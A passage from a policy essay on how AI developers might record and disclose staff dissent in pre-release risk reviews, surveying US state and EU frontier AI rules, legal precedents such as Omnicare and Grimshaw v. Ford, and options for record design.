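A dissent record could plausibly give staff less reason to go outside the company, but this claim has weaker support. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous process for raising concerns about risk, and not to punish people who went public after other processes had failed. This suggests that some staff would rather try an internal route first. But Michael Peck had a formal route at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an environmental group still published his filing while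 the appeal was pending. A dissent record would probably satisfy some employees who feel unheard. It would do less for those who have been heard and still think the company is about to do something dangerous, and it would give them a better document to leak.

### Risks to safety and candour

A precise dissent could help an attacker. If the dissenters had listed the questions that the company's filters fail to block, anyone reading the entry could have used the list. The public version need only state what kind of evidence is missing, as the invented entry does when it describes the test as too short. Outsiders then can't check how strong the hidden part of the argument is, unless a reviewer who has seen it tells them how much it matters, as METR did for some of Anthropic's redactions.

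Leaving out names protects dissenters from reprisal less than it seems to. Two dissenters among seven reviewers could be any of 21 pairs, but a manager who knows that four of the reviewers support the release has only three pairs left to consider. In the invented entry, the detail about teaching beginners narrows the possibilities further, because only three of the reviewers have done so. That detail also helps readers judge the dissent, so removing it would make the entry less useful. Making disagreement routine protects dissenters better. All seven reviewers had to write down a probability, so the two dissenters did not have to volunteer or file anything extra.

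Some people may dissent to gain influence or attention. A reviewer has a reason to call for a trial that their own team would run, much as the Air Force had a reason to expect more Soviet bombers. The company can ask dissenters to state such interests, put odds on their claims, and name a result that would change their minds. Someone who only wants attention will find this harder than calling the report complacent. The company shouldn't exclude dissenters for having an interest, though, since the report's owner has one too.

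A company might also record a dissent and then ignore it. The record could even make a risky release easier, because leaders may feel they have dealt with a concern once it is in the file. A review date alone doesn't prevent this, because the company earns money from unrestricted access during the trial and so has a reason to let the trial run late. In the invented entry, the restriction takes effect automatically if there is no result by 30 April, which gives the company a reason to finish on time.

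Finally, reviewers may soften their views once they know that others will read them, as newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have done. Probabilities are harder to soften unnoticed than adjectives, but a nervous reviewer who thinks the probability is 40 percent can still write 9 percent, and so avoid triggering the restriction. Collecting the first answers before anyone has seen a draft or heard from a manager should reduce this softening, but can't eliminate it, because reviewers know the 10 percent rule from the start.

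### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for their developers. Neither the laws nor the code requires developers to record dissent.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk documents | Published safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, with the framework due from 2028 | Full report to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary |
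| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Illegal, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same | The EU's AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to the regulator's requests |
| Outside checks | Developer must describe its use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, or a justification for not using them |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on serious risks | None in the act | Much the same as California | Protection is an example of good practice; a separate EU directive also applies |
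| Recorded dissent | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level assistance with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so a public statement about how much a model helps a novice could well fall under these laws.

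AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act, contains the rule that matters most for an unpublished dissent. Developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, but statements that were both sincere and reasonable in the situation are exempt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

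The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban and exception, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, an earlier text that the legislature has since replaced also prohibited knowing "omissions" in the required documents and protected employees from retaliation. A developer that left out an important dissent would have faced a clearer risk under that wording. Under the final version, a prosecutor would have to show that the omission made something the developer published misleading.

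Only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and lets the auditor see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish the report, with any redactions, within 30 days. Because the audit checks whether the company followed its procedures, an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose estimate of novice risk was badly wrong.

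Even so, a developer could use these laws to make its own promise to record dissent enforceable. Each state law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and penalises them if they don't. If a company promised in its framework that every reviewer would give odds and that the owner would answer dissents, a state attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke that promise. In Illinois, an auditor would also have a reason to check. But because the promise would be enforceable, a cautious legal department may advise leaving it out.

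The whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois acts cover an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The employee in the invented entry thinks a judgment may be wrong, which might not meet either test. Neither act protects the contractor, because both cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. California's legislators removed contractors from their bill.

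Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. California's SB 53 contains these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. The channel would be useful to someone who suspects concealment, but it is poorly suited to an ordinary scientific dispute because the reviewer would first have to allege a danger or a violation.

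The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closest to requiring the contents of a dissent record. Under the code, before releasing a model, a developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable, names foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describes how the company made its decision. One such condition would be a trial result that reverses the judgment on novices. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of enforcement to August 2026.

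The report must also include the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". The AI Office could reasonably argue that a five-to-two split on the judgment that decides a release is relevant. The code doesn't state this, so a developer could reply that the report need only explain its own conclusion. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them, while the public gets at most a summary.

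The code lists open challenge of decisions, anonymous staff surveys and a ban on retaliation as examples of a "healthy risk culture", so a company can follow it without recording who challenged what. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting described a legal gap in whistleblower protection and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since done.

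### When a published claim leaves out a dissent

The closest legal parallel to an unpublished dissent is a US Supreme Court case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. In the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public, Omnicare said it believed its contracts were legal. Investors sued after the government accused the company of involvement in illegal kickbacks. They alleged that one of Omnicare's own lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened risk of liability, and that the company had not disclosed the warning.

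In March 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not untrue just because it later proves wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can still be liable for a sincere opinion if it omits material facts about what it knew or how it investigated, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had done this. Those courts had to consider the lawyer's seniority and expertise and any other legal advice the company had received.

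The court did not require companies to disclose every disagreement. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* gives the example of a company that relied on several legal reviews, although one junior lawyer disagreed. The company probably wouldn't need to disclose that disagreement. Investors also have to identify the particular facts the company left out, which the court called "no small task", according to JD Supra.

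The decision interprets securities law, so it would apply directly to an AI developer only if the claim appeared in a registration statement. Courts need not read the new state laws the same way. But Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois act to securities law because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge. The court's reasoning is also a sensible guide to what could mislead a reader.

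Suppose the company in the invented example published one of three sentences based on the same file. If it wrote that "our expert reviewers found that the model gives novices little help", readers would probably think that the reviewers had agreed, which is false. If it wrote "we believe that the model gives novices little help", whether it misled readers would depend on the context. Two dissenters out of seven, both with relevant laboratory experience, are much harder to dismiss than one junior lawyer. If it published the summary line from the entry, it would be difficult to argue that it had misled anyone about the split. The legal risk would therefore come mostly from differences between the file and the published claim.

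Omnicare's investors used an internal warning to challenge a statement, while the plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* used internal evidence to show that Ford knew its car was dangerous. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Jurors learned that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear impact at about 20 miles an hour, and that a company study had recommended delaying a protective device for the tank to save $20.9 million. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers had gone ahead with the car knowing about the danger and about cheap ways to reduce it.

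The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that amount in 1981, finding enough evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded its customers' safety. Test results, a cost study and one man's testimony were enough, without any formal dissent. An AI developer that avoids keeping a dissent record will still have test results, messages between employees, and former employees who can testify. The state AI laws don't remove this exposure. New York's and Illinois's laws create no new right for private citizens to sue, but all three leave obligations under other laws in place.

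A formal record would nevertheless make a plaintiff's work easier. A signed page giving a 40 percent chance of error is more striking in court than scattered messages. Suppose a developer records 50 dissents and releases its models anyway, and five of the dissents turn out to be right. A victim's lawyer will show the jury one of the five. The developer can reply that the other 45 were wrong, but jurors who have just heard about a death may not find this persuasive.

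The best defence is the company's reply, which the record also contains. The California exception requires a statement to be sincere and reasonable, and a reply written before the release is much better evidence of this than an explanation written after a lawsuit begins. The reply helps only if the company answered well. If the owner of the invented report had written "noted" and done nothing, the entry would have shown that the company understood the objection and had no answer to it.

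Developers could try to reduce their legal exposure in two ways, and both would damage the record. They could send every dissent to a lawyer in the hope that attorney-client privilege would keep it out of court. This might not work, because privilege protects requests for legal advice but generally not the underlying facts. And if evaluators couldn't see the dissent, they couldn't design an experiment to resolve it. Developers could also publish less. A comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is a fair concern about voluntary statements such as interviews and blog posts, but the law requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

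Legislators could reduce the fear of lawsuits more directly. US law already bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using a dissent but let them use the tests behind it. Engineers might then write more frankly. However, the rule would also protect a company that ignored a good warning, so it should probably cover only dissents that the company answered on time and sent to a regulator.

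### Choosing a design

Companies can vary what they publish, whom they name, who holds the file and when outsiders see it. Each choice reduces some of the risks but also has drawbacks.

| Design | Main risks it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full internal file, short public summary | Disclosure of hazardous details | Outsiders must trust the company's summary |
| Counts in place of names | Reprisal and dissent for publicity | Readers can't fully judge expertise or interests |
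| Dissents lodged with an outside body | Reprisal, late changes to the text, and dissent that the company ignores | More people hold sensitive material, and the body needs staff who understand it |
| Delayed publication | Hazardous details, publicity-seeking and some softening of views | Outsiders learn of the dispute too late to influence the release |

A full internal file with a public summary is the easiest design to adopt, because companies already publish shortened versions of their risk reports. It works well if the dissenters approve the sentence about their position. Otherwise, the company could summarize a dissenter's estimate of a 40 percent chance of error as "some reviewers noted limitations in the test". A court could still obtain the internal file, so this design does little to reduce the risk of lawsuits unless the summary is accurate.

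Publishing counts works better for a large panel than a small one. A company with seven reviewers could add a few outside experts, which would make the dissenters harder to identify and reduce the influence of its own employees. It should still publish how many people on each side have relevant experience. In the invented example, a reader would want to know that two of the three reviewers who had taught beginners dissented.

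An outside body makes it harder for a company to ignore a dissent or change it later, provided that the body receives a copy on the day the dissenter signs it and has the right to demand an answer. A regulator has authority, but employees may hesitate to report a modest scientific doubt to an agency that can fine their employer. A private reviewer such as METR may hear more candid doubts but depends on the company for access. The Illinois auditors would already see much of the necessary material, but they will come only once a year and the company will pay them.

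The EU code offers a model for publishing an outsider's dissent without making the company endorse it. Developers are to attach available reports by outside evaluators to the version they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings. A company could treat dissents by outside reviewers the same way. Its own employees would need a separate arrangement, since they can't easily publish what their employer wants to keep private.

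Any delay in publishing a dissent about an AI model has to be short for the dissent to be useful. A dissent published after five years, like the Federal Reserve's transcripts, would interest historians but come too late to inform the decision to release the model. The EU code generally requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and six months is a reasonable limit for the delay too. In the invented dispute, the company could publish the full reasoning when the trial results are reported, removing only the hazardous details.

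The designs work best in combination. On the day of release, the company would publish the number of dissenters on each decisive judgment, their odds, their main reason and the review date. It would keep names and hazardous details in the internal file, and an outside body would hold a copy of that file. Outsiders would get the fuller text when the dispute ended, or after six months if it was still unresolved. A dissent that proved right would still create legal risk, and colleagues might still guess who wrote it. A developer that wants to limit its commitment could start with the two or three judgments that decide whether it releases a model, and write only those into its safety framework.
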